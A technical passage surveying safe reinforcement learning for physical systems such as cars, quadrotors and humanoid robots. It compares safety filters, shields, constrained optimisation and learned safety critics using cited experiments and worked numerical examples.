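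What to record also depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. If the policy almost never brakes fully, a record of full braking violates that assumption. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that another controller chose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy.

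### Comparing the choices on the same tasks

In the final version of their benchmark, published in 2023, Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with five algorithms (SAC, TD3, DQN and two versions of PPO) and repeated every configuration with ten random seeds. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. All three methods used the same invariant set, which made the comparison fair.

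None of the filtered policies broke a safety rule, while the unfiltered ones kept breaking them even after their performance levelled off. Averaged over the five algorithms on the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking and needed fewer interventions than projection. The filtered policies also performed better at the start of training and learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster.

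Penalizing interventions gave the best results with both replacement and projection. It raised the reward above the average of the unfiltered policies and led to the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, most clearly with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement moves the action further from anything the policy would have chosen.

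They recommend replacing unsafe actions with the fallback's command and penalising the policy, a simple method that was among the best in their tests. This advice fits tasks like theirs, in which the goal is also the safest state. If a car gains time by braking late, a penalty could push the policy away from the fastest safe behaviour. Evidence from other tasks is thin. Ceusters and colleagues found that, in energy management, replacing unsafe actions with a fallback's worked better than replacing them with random safe ones. Brosowsky and colleagues found that policies learned a car-following task slightly faster with masking than with projection.

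### Policies that come to depend on the filter

A policy trained only with a safety filter in place may never learn to act safely without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how often this happens in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 configurations, and evaluated each final policy 100 times both with and without the filter. The policies had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 m of its target at less than 0.2 m/s, while obeying a speed limit that fell as it approached.

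The filters either switched to a fallback or corrected the command. Some used a precomputed safe set, and others simulated the fallback at every step. The table gives the docking results for switching filters, from runs in which PPO stored the proposed action.

| Task and type of switch | Penalty for interventions | Docked with filter | Docked without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% |
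| 2D, simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulated fallback | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulated fallback | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, precomputed set | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, precomputed set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter, that a penalty makes this less likely, and that the outcome depends partly on the random seed. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained with the proposed action stored were equally successful with and without the filter.

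However, a policy can depend on the filter and still have a high success rate without it. With the precomputed set and no penalty, the policies docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they broke the speed limit in an average of 155 of the 230 steps in a run. With a penalty during training, they broke it in an average of about 1 in 703 steps. Tests for dependence should therefore count violations as well as successes.

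Storing the executed action worked poorly with PPO, as the mismatch described above would suggest. In two-dimensional docking with the precomputed set, PPO policies trained this way never docked, even with the filter. On the pendulum, the filter intervened in about 28 of 200 steps, and without it the pendulum left its safe range after an average of 65 steps. SAC learned the pendulum task well when trained on executed actions.

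Hamilton and colleagues also report that on-policy algorithms benefit more than off-policy ones from training with a filter. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because the rewards had been tuned for PPO, and SAC docked in fewer than 6% of two-dimensional runs with the precomputed set, whichever record it stored. Their finding that training with a switch produces better policies than training with a correcting filter is better supported. They attribute this to switches intervening late, which leaves the policy more freedom to explore.

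The most consistently successful policies in the study were trained without a filter and penalized for violations. Training this way is an option in a simulator, where violations do no damage.

### The size of the penalty

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how the size of the penalty affects the policy's dependence on the filter. They used PPO to train a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space. A predictive safety filter corrected the commands, and the penalty was a weight α times the squared size of each correction. For each training run, they drew random starting states until the filter's optimisation had a solution, meaning that the filter could find a safe plan from that state.

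The table gives average points out of 250, over five training seeds and 100 starting states.

| Training | Points with filter | Points without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

When the penalty was small, the policy scored well with the filter but was useless without it. Raising the penalty α to 10 removed this difference but lowered the score by about 3 points, and raising it further made the policy too cautious. Every policy broke the constraints when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, even those that scored equally well without it, although policies trained with larger penalties broke them less often.

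Training with the filter improved final performance only slightly. A policy trained without it, but with a well-chosen penalty for violations, scored 210 when run with the filter, and individual results varied by about 14 points. The filter had a much larger effect during training, where policies broke a constraint in 67–83% of steps without it and about 0.2% with it. Some violations remained because the filter used softened constraints to ensure that its optimisation always had a solution.

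Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but with filtering and safe starting states, the policy reached 80% of its final score in a tenth of the steps that unfiltered training took. This trade-off is worthwhile on a real machine, where each step takes time and may cause wear, but less clearly so in a fast simulator.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

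*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how good a policy can become, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. The proof compares the filtered policy with the best policy that never enters an unsafe state, so it does not guarantee that the filtered policy will perform as well as one that takes risks.

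A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set. It passes every action that is certain to keep the system in that set, and it replaces every other action with one that does. The theorem has three parts:

1. Every training run that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the algorithm proposes.
2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges behind the filter.
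3. If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

The last part follows from an equation for V(s), the best return that a controller can achieve from state s:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over possible next states s′. For the best safe policy, the maximum covers all safe actions. For a policy behind the filter, it covers every action the policy can propose, but the reward and next state depend on the action the machine executes. The filter passes every safe action and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so the actions the machine can execute are exactly the safe actions. Both problems therefore have the same equation, which has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1.

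In the car example, the policy can propose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s², but the car only executes accelerations from −5 to 0.4 m/s². A policy trained on the safe range alone could choose from the same executed accelerations. The proof holds for both replacement and projection, so the best achievable result is the same with either method, and the differences that Krasowski and colleagues measured between them must come from how well the algorithms learn.

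The theorem also helps explain how a policy can come to depend on its filter. If the designers reward only a short trip, a policy that always proposes to accelerate is optimal behind a projecting filter, because the filter lets the car go as fast as it safely can and then brakes it just in time. Without the filter, the same policy drives into the wall. The third part of the theorem therefore applies only to the policy combined with its filter.

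A penalty for interventions rules out such a policy without lowering the best possible return, because an optimal policy can propose each safe action directly and never incur the penalty. During training, however, policies usually add noise to their actions, so they sometimes trigger the filter by accident near the edge of the safe set. A large penalty keeps them away from that edge, which may be why the quadrotor's score fell at α = 100.

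### Real filters and the assumptions of the theorem

Filters on real machines are usually imperfect because engineers seldom know the largest safe set. The same equation implies that if a filter passes every action that keeps the system in a smaller safe set, the fallback's recoverable region, training can approach the best policy within that region but cannot produce a better one.

Suppose the car starts 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, its top speed, and has to stop at the wall as soon as possible. With a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s², it can cruise for 3 seconds and brake for 4, for a total of 7. With a gentler fallback that brakes at 2.5 m/s², a Simplex switch requires a distance of at least 80 m at that speed, so the car can cruise for only 1 second and must then brake for 8, for a total of 9. The policy could brake harder, but the switch hands control to the fallback before the car is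 close enough to the wall for harder braking to save time. To recover the 2 seconds, engineers have to improve the fallback or use a less restrictive filter.

The theorem also assumes that the filter always responds the same way to a given proposal in a given state. A latched switch breaks this assumption because it may reject a safe command while the fallback is still in control. Engineers can restore the assumption by adding the latch's status to the state the policy receives. This is harder to do for a filter such as gatekeeper, whose decision depends on a stored plan and on what the current policy would do next. The filter's behaviour therefore changes as the policy changes during training.

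Another weakness is that the theorem only preserves whatever convergence guarantee the algorithm already has, and only if the algorithm still explores enough behind the filter. Simpler methods, such as Q-learning with a table of values, have such guarantees, but training a large neural network can still stop at a poor policy.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks. In one, a small car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained policies with SAC behind two filters and compared them with unfiltered SAC and with constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected cost of violations. They ran each method with five seeds.

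Both filters relied on a learned fallback, so neither was perfect. One simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and accepted a command only if the car could reach a safe stop. With this filter, there were no violations on either task. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones, and on the circle task, the policy with the simulation-based filter had clearly higher returns than the rest.

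These results suggest that an imperfect filter can be good enough. The lead on the circle task comes from faster or better learning, because the theorem guarantees only that a filtered policy can equal the best safe policy. Training the fallback took two million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the policies, so the count of zero violations covers only policy training, the later and shorter stage. The car was simulated, so the filter's predictions never had to match the behavior of a physical machine.

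### Projection as part of the environment or the policy

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm needs no information about it. When the filter is a projection, engineers can instead make it the last layer of the policy network and let the algorithm calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that both designs have the same best possible return, which agrees with the theorem by Oh and colleagues. The training updates are also identical for algorithms in which the policy samples its actions from a distribution and the critic estimates only the value of states.

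The designs differ for deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, but both are prone to what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which projection turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. At 43.0 m, for example, proposals of 1 and 2 m/s² both become 0.4 m/s² and earn the same return. An algorithm that improves the policy by small steps gets no indication that 1 m/s² is closer to a safe action than 2 m/s².

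Aliasing, in which the filter maps several proposals to the same action, does more harm when the projection is part of the policy than when the filter is part of the environment. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would give all these proposals the same value, so its slope between them would be zero, but a real critic's errors can leave enough of a slope for learning to continue. With the projection in the policy, the algorithm calculates exactly how a small change in the proposal affects the action, and between aliased proposals that effect is zero.

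A penalty proportional to the squared correction solves the problem in the first design. A proposal of 2 m/s² is 1.6 m/s² above the safe limit and receives a penalty of 2.56 times the penalty weight, while a proposal of 1 m/s² receives 0.36 times the weight. A constant penalty would be the same for both, so it still wouldn't show the policy which direction to move. When the projection is inside the policy, a reward penalty does not restore the lost slope. Engineers can instead add the squared correction directly to the training objective or train a separate critic to predict future penalties.

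Markgraf and colleagues tested these versions on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs per setting. With a deterministic algorithm and no remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better than projection inside the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. With the best remedy and the best of four penalty weights, projection inside the policy was at least as good on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Leaving the filter in the environment and penalising the size of each correction is the sensible starting point for most projects.

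### Learning that continues in operation

A policy can continue to learn after it is installed. The safety proof still holds after each update if the filter's decisions do not depend on the policy. An updated policy may perform worse than the old one, however, so engineers should keep a copy of the old one to restore if needed.

The Neural Simplex Architecture by Phan and colleagues retrains the policy on interventions while the machine is running. Hamilton and colleagues describe a version that stores two records for each intervention. One contains the fallback's action and its real result, and the other contains the rejected action and the estimated reward and next state it would have produced. A filter that simulates commands will already have calculated that next state. With the second record, the policy can learn about dangerous actions that the machine never carried out.

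A one-step estimate may not reflect the danger, though. If the car at 43.0 m had accelerated at 2 m/s², it would have been 41.0 m from the wall at 20.4 m/s a tenth of a second later. It would not have broken a rule yet, so the estimated reward would still be −0.1. But even under full braking, it would have hit the wall 3.6 seconds later at about 2.6 m/s. The critic has not been trained on states that the filter always prevents, so it may rate this one as harmless. Engineers can avoid this by assigning a large negative reward to any estimated state outside the recoverable region.

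Hamilton and colleagues did not test this version in their experiments but planned to do so later. As described, it works only with off-policy algorithms because the fallback's actions do not come from the policy.

In a teacher-student design, the policy learns from the actions of the filter or fallback. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an off-policy algorithm can treat the filter as an expert and store its safe actions. Pham and colleagues combined this approach with a penalty when training a robot arm. According to Markgraf and colleagues, Pham's method makes one update for the unsafe action, with a penalty, and another for the safe action.

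The algorithm can learn from the fallback's actions without copying them. The car's fallback always brakes fully, so a policy that copied it everywhere would stop long before the wall. If the records include the reward, the algorithm can learn that braking is valuable near the edge of the safe set and wastes time elsewhere.

Continued learning also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that only the policy changes. If engineers enlarge the recoverable region while the machine runs, as Maderbacher and colleagues do, commands that used to trigger the fallback now reach the machine, so old records of those commands are wrong. Records of executed actions remain correct because they describe the machine itself, which makes them the better choice when the filter is likely to change.

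### Whether the filter may be removed

Engineers should keep the filter running whenever a violation could cause serious harm, because training does not extend the safety proof to the policy itself. Without their filters, Yun and colleagues' quadrotor broke safety rules, and so did every policy that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained.

A clean test record is not enough to justify removing the filter. If a policy completes 100 unfiltered test runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as 3% per run at the 95% confidence level. Removing the filter is reasonable if engineers have proved the policy itself safe under the same assumptions, or if violations do so little damage that a soft constraint would have been enough.

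Switching the filter off in a simulator is still useful because the number of violations indicates how much the policy relies on the fallback. If the number is too high, engineers can raise the intervention penalty. They should also repeat the performance tests whenever they replace the filter, because a policy trained behind one filter may work poorly behind another, even if the new one is equally safe.

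## Training when no verified fallback exists

For many machines, engineers have neither a verified fallback nor a model they trust enough to build one from. A humanoid robot with 29 joints, for example, has too many state variables for grid-based computation, and the contact between its feet and the ground is hard to model. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy for a machine that might respond in any way. Engineers can let the policy learn from its own violations, usually in a simulator, or they can assume enough about the machine to limit the risk from the start.

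### Limiting the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a budget d to the usual learning problem. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the task as finding the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

J_r is the expected return, and J_c is the same expected sum with costs in place of rewards. For the car, the reward could be −1 for each second of the trip and the cost could be 1 for a collision. Without discounting, a budget of 0.01 then allows an average of one collision per hundred trips.

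The Lagrangian method combines the two quantities into one objective, J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d). The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and the algorithm adjusts it during training:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate J_r and J_c.
2. Change the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_c − d), where η is a step size, or with zero if the result is negative.
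4. Repeat from step 1.

Suppose the algorithm must choose between a cautious policy that never crashes and one that brakes late, earns two more points per trip and crashes in 5% of trips. With η = 50 and λ starting at zero, each round of late braking raises λ by 50 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 2. Late braking remains the better choice until its expected penalty, 0.05λ, reaches two points at λ = 40, which takes 20 rounds. If each round has 100 trips, the car crashes about 100 times before the algorithm changes its policy.

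The cautious policy then lowers λ by 0.5 per round, and after a few rounds late braking becomes the better choice again. In the long run, the algorithm uses late braking in one round out of five, so the crash rate averages exactly 1%. A neural network changes more gradually, but its training can oscillate in a similar way. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint search for λ and the policy as an unstable saddle-point problem.

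Other algorithms avoid the multiplier. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the size of each policy update and chooses the update so that the predicted cost stays approximately within the budget. CRPO alternates between updates that increase the return and updates that reduce the cost. Both algorithms still have to violate the constraints during training to learn what violates them.

### What an average budget allows

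A policy that crashes in 1 of 100 episodes meets a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per episode. The limit applies to the average over episodes, not to any single episode. Over 100 episodes, this policy has a 63% chance of crashing at least once, and over 1,000 episodes it crashes ten times on average.

The average can also hide danger concentrated in rare conditions. If 1% of trips take place on ice, a policy that crashes on every icy trip and no others meets the same budget. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a positive budget can permit rare but catastrophic violations, and that a policy that stays within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

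Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a crash, so a budget of 0.01 would allow crashes at that step in about 7.5% of trips. Small batches also make the estimated crash rate inaccurate. A policy that crashes in 2% of trips, twice the budget, completes 100 trips without a crash about 13% of the time, and the algorithm then lowers λ.

Setting the violation budget to zero would in principle rule out violations, but no finite batch can show that the crash rate is exactly zero. The penalty weight λ also can never fall under a zero budget, so one early crash may leave the policy permanently overcautious.

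### Probabilistic shields

A probabilistic shield limits the chance of a violation no matter which policy proposes the actions. If a crash ends the trip, limiting the chance of a crash to 1% per trip is equivalent to setting an undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected crashes per trip, but a shield can enforce the limit from the first trip. The shield needs a model with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities to do this.

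Some shields of this kind give no guarantee. The common δ-shield compares the risk of the proposed action with the lowest risk available in that state and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this guarantees nothing about the whole run, because tolerable risks add up. Their example amounts to a robot that passes three points, each with a 10% chance of destroying it, and can take a detour around either of the first two. Skipping one detour, judged separately, raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19%. A shield that tolerates twice the lowest risk therefore lets the robot skip both, and the total risk is 27%, which would exceed a 20% limit.

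Heck and colleagues also prove that, for some systems, no shield can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with safe policies. Suppose a robot enters a left or right corridor with equal probability, and in either one it can stop or drive on and crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that drives on in only one corridor crashes half the time, which is just within the limit, but a policy that drives on in both always crashes. When the robot drives on in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so it must either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one.

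A pessimistic shield uses worst-case assumptions about the paths the robot did not take. It is safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield, which allows only the actions with the lowest risk. An optimistic shield uses best-case assumptions and allows every safe policy, along with some unsafe ones.

In Heck and colleagues' most useful design, the shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds recorded choices one at a time, with a check each time of the worst policy it would then allow. The shield can keep adding choices in operation, but only between episodes. If it could add them during an episode, it would let the robot keep driving down whichever corridor it entered, and the robot would always crash.

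When the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield has to estimate the risk. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a recovery policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a rule, without discounting later violations. The shield allows the main policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then following the recovery policy is below a step budget εₜ. They prove that if the step budgets add up to at most ε, the probability of a violation in the whole run is at most ε.

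As printed, the theorem also allows the recovery policy a risk of almost ε from the starting state, which can add to the risk of an approved action. With ε = 1%, an unavoidable starting risk of 0.9% followed by an approved action with a risk of 0.4% gives a total of about 1.3%. The bound holds if the sum of the starting risk and all the step budgets is at most ε.

The theorem also requires correct risk estimates. If the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting, Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee applies once it has tried every action in every state on the order of (H/ε′)² |S| ln(|A||S|/δ) times. H is the number of steps within which any danger must appear, ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. With H = 20, ε′ = 0.01, 1,000 states, five actions and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must try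 each action in each state about 50 billion times, before any constant factor. These tries include the dangerous actions, so the guarantee does not cover a machine while it collects the data. A third version estimates the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged.

### Learned safety critics and filters

For a machine with continuous states, a neural network called a safety critic can estimate how dangerous each action is. Recovery RL pairs such a critic with a learned recovery policy. Goodall and Belardinelli note that Recovery RL has no explicit safety guarantee, and that its critic estimates the risk of the main policy and the recovery policy acting together. An unsafe main policy can therefore make an action look dangerous even if the recovery policy could have kept the machine safe afterward, and this leads to unnecessary interventions.

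Zhang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the danger under the best possible later actions. They measure harm with a function h(s) that is positive when the machine breaks a rule. The ideal critic gives the highest harm that will occur after action a:

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

For the car, h is the negative of the distance to the wall. If the car is 43.0 m from the wall, moving at 20.2 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it will then need about 0.65 m more than the remaining distance to stop, so Q is 0.65. A filter that requires Q ≤ 0 correctly rejects this action.

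Zhang and colleagues train the network with a discounted version of this equation, which replaces the right-hand side with (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min Q(s′, a′)}. Discounting makes later harm look smaller. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value for the same action is about −5, so even with a perfectly trained critic, the filter would accept an action that leads to a crash. With γ = 0.999, the value is just above zero and the filter would reject the action. A safety margin can compensate, but without a model, engineers cannot calculate how large it must be.

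The filter is a second network. Its training penalises the size of each correction and, much more heavily, any corrected action that the critic rates as unsafe. If the critic rates every action as unsafe, the same penalty pushes the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm, whereas a filter that only searches for safe actions would find none. In one test, a humanoid that had been pushed too hard to stay upright fell away from the area it was supposed to keep clear.

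FAITH's supporting theorem assumes a perfect filter. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not provide a guarantee for the deployed controller because of discounting, the finite safety penalty and learning errors. Wu and colleagues train their critic and fallback against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail, which exposes more weaknesses than random exploration. Their theorem also assumes a perfect filter, and they leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

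### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

For each combination of state and action z, a Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. Vignola and colleagues rely on a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true outcome f(z) stays within a margin of error βσ(z):

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z), where β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

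Here m is the number of state variables, and Γ is the most information about f that the observations so far could have provided. The engineers choose a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the outcomes at two points are related, and B is an upper limit on f's complexity, measured with that kernel.

Suppose the car's maximum braking is unknown, and the model predicts 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1. With B = 1, Γ = 3, m = 1 and δ = 0.01, β is about 5.1. The brakes should then deliver at least 4.49 m/s², and the car needs 44.5 m to stop from 20 m/s. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.02 and raise Γ to 10, the stopping distance falls to 41.1 m.

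The margins are right for every state, action and episode at once with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, there may be a 1% chance that they are wrong somewhere, in which case the car could crash on every trip. The data also cannot confirm B, because a patch of ice between two recorded states would make f much more complicated without showing up in the recordings.

A policy must then be safe for every model within the margins, which is usually too hard to compute. Vignola and colleagues instead draw M random models from the Gaussian process and require the policy to meet its cost budget in all of them, with tightened limits. For one of the samples to be close enough to the real machine with probability 1 − δ, M must be at least

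ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ is larger the closer the match has to be. With δ = 0.01 and φ = 3, two state variables and B = 1 require about 5,000 samples, while four variables and B = 2 require about 2.2 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers. Even when it applies, it only limits the expected cost of each episode.

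*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, also by Goodall and Belardinelli, limits the probability of a violation instead. It works like model predictive shielding but predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for every step of the fallback's path. Engineers supply the linear fallback and the invariant set. All the ellipsoids must stay clear of unsafe states, and the last must lie in the invariant set. A tolerance of 0.01% per step guarantees only a 90% probability that an episode of 1,000 steps will be safe.

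The theorem assumes that the physics has no sudden jumps, that the margins are right with probability 1 − δ, and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. In the method's original tests on an obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions failed a normality check at 13 of 21 steps, although with 5,000 samples the check detects even small departures from normality.

The stated tolerance is also too optimistic, because the size of the ellipsoids comes from a one-variable normal distribution. At a tolerance of 0.01%, such an ellipsoid contains about 99.2% of the probability for four state variables and only 76% for eleven. The check does limit the chance of crossing any one flat boundary at any one predicted step to 0.01%, but these chances add up over all boundaries and steps. With four boundaries and 100 steps, the risk of a single decision could be as high as 4%.

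### Exploring from a cautious policy

Engineers sometimes have a policy from old recordings or a rough simulator that performs poorly but appears to be safe. SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, uses this prior policy as its fallback. At each step, it does the following:

1. Add up the cost of the episode so far.
2. Make a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the machine takes the new policy's action and then follows the prior policy.
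3. If the total is below the budget, execute the new policy's action. Otherwise, execute the prior policy's action.

Suppose each step too close to an obstacle uses one unit of a budget of 25 per episode. If the robot has used 14 units and the pessimistic estimate of further use is 8, the total is 22, so the new policy may act. Once the robot has used 18, the same estimate brings the total to 26, so the prior policy takes over.

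The algorithm trains the new policy in a learned model, where an episode ends when the prior policy would take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the return the prior policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid a takeover only where it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The resulting data shrink the margins, which lets the new policy act more often.

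Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They assume normally distributed noise, known limits on how sharply the physics, rewards and costs can change, a known bound B for the kernel, and correct margins of error. The prior policy must meet the budget for every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. A good service record alone does not satisfy these conditions.

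The pessimistic estimate adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. In the theorem, this multiple is C(γ/(1 − γ))(1 + √m)β/σ_w, where C is at least the largest possible cost of a step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, six state variables, β = 5 and σ_w = 0.1, the multiple is about 17,000, so an uncertainty of 0.001 adds 17 to the cost of a step. An algorithm that followed the theorem exactly would rarely let the new policy act until the model was extremely accurate.

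For larger tasks, Wendl and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. The networks may agree and still be wrong where data are missing, so the theorem covers this version only if engineers can show that the disagreement bounds the true error.

### Violations during and after training

The first three rows of the table come from the same ten simulated tasks, which include balancing a pole, avoiding obstacles and hopping on one leg. "PPO-Lagrangian" is PPO with the multiplier described above.

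| Method and test | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, ten tasks | Learns from violations | 90–100% of episodes safe, depending on the task |
| PPO-Lagrangian, ten tasks | Learns from violations | 0–100% safe, with no safe episodes on four tasks |
| Gaussian process shield, ten tasks | Some violations until the model was accurate | 100% safe on every task |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Average cost within budget throughout | Average cost within budget |
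| FAITH, walking humanoid | Keeps violations as training data | 2 of 4,096 episodes unsafe |
| FAITH, humanoid pushed at the start | Keeps violations as training data | 596 of 4,096 episodes unsafe |
| Wu and colleagues, two four-legged robots competing | Filter learns from simulated failures | 10–12% of games unsafe |

The Gaussian process shield had a perfect final safety record, but the theorem does not cover the random experience at the start of training. On the hopping task, the shield intervened at every step, so the fallback chose every action instead of the learned policy. On one pole-balancing task, the shielded policy earned a return of 31, while CPO earned 152 and was safe in 98% of episodes.

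SOOPER also kept its measured costs within budget while learning on a real remote-controlled race car, and roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five repetitions. The car could still have come too close to an obstacle without exceeding the budget.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, each robot had to reach the other's end of the field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Adding their learned filter to PPO-Lagrangian policies that had trained without it raised the share of safe games in the symmetric version from 69% to 92%, but about one game in twelve still contained a violation.

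### Whether to call these methods safe

The strongest reason to use learned filters is that they work on machines no available proof covers. Without a filter, the walking humanoid entered the protected area in 804 of 4,096 episodes. FAITH reduced this to two while keeping 97% of the return, and it needed no model of the robot's physics. For the pushed humanoid, it cut unsafe episodes from 3,214 to 596.

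Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler filter, a barrier function that treats the robot as a body that can change its velocity instantly. In the walking test, its two most cautious settings each matched FAITH's two violations but earned 8% and 11% less return. In the pushing test, its best setting had 634 unsafe episodes. On this evidence, the learned filter's main advantage in walking is higher return, and a crude model is worth trying before engineers conclude that they have no usable one.

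These methods arguably shouldn't be called safe, because their violation rates are measurements that may not hold under other conditions. Even under the test conditions, two violations in 4,096 episodes are consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.15% at the 95% confidence level. The results can also depend heavily on training choices. On a one-dimensional test problem, cutting FAITH's maximum safety penalty to a quarter of its original value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. Leaving out training data from the recovery policy reduced the share to 84%. A badly trained network can make the filter in these methods accept dangerous actions, whereas in the designs with a certified terminal set described earlier, it makes the filter more cautious.

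Engineers can still make accurate claims about such a system. After training with a cost budget, they can report the measured average cost, and should add how often the worst outcomes occurred. With a Gaussian process, they can claim a probability of safety or a limit on expected cost if they state the kernel, the value of B, the reason for trusting the margins, and the policy or fallback they started from. For a learned critic or filter, they can report the number of violations, the number of episodes and the test conditions. They should also say how they selected the final network. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used separate validation runs to choose the safest of three saved versions.

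If engineers later obtain a model with a disturbance bound and a certified terminal set, they can reuse the learned recovery policy to steer the system into that set and aim for a hard guarantee.

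## Checking the learned policy itself

A proven fallback keeps the machine safe in the model whatever the policy does, but engineers still need to examine the policy. Every takeover reduces performance and depends on the fallback's assumptions being true. On the wet road described earlier, a policy that brakes early may never need the missing braking force, while one that relies on last-moment rescues will send the car into the wall. The whole system's failure rate also depends on how often the policy needs rescuing. For machines without a proven fallback, such as the humanoid, engineers have only the evidence about the policy and its learned filter.

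### Following every possible state

A tool that verifies a policy has to follow the network and the machine together, because each command changes the state that the network receives next. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, did this for an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. With a linear model of the car, the cycle runs as follows:

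1. Start with the set X₀ of all states in which the car might begin.
2. Push X₀ through the network to get the set U₀ of all commands it could give.
3. Apply the model, x₁ = Ax₀ + Bu₀, to every state and its command. This gives the next set, X₁.
4. Check X₁ for unsafe states and repeat from step 2 with X₁.

The second step is difficult because many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When a unit's input could be either positive or negative, an exact calculation splits the set in two and follows both parts. Twenty such units could produce up to about a million sets in one step. Most tools therefore enclose the pieces in one simpler set. Checking this over-approximation cannot miss a failure of the model, but the set contains states that the machine can never reach, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

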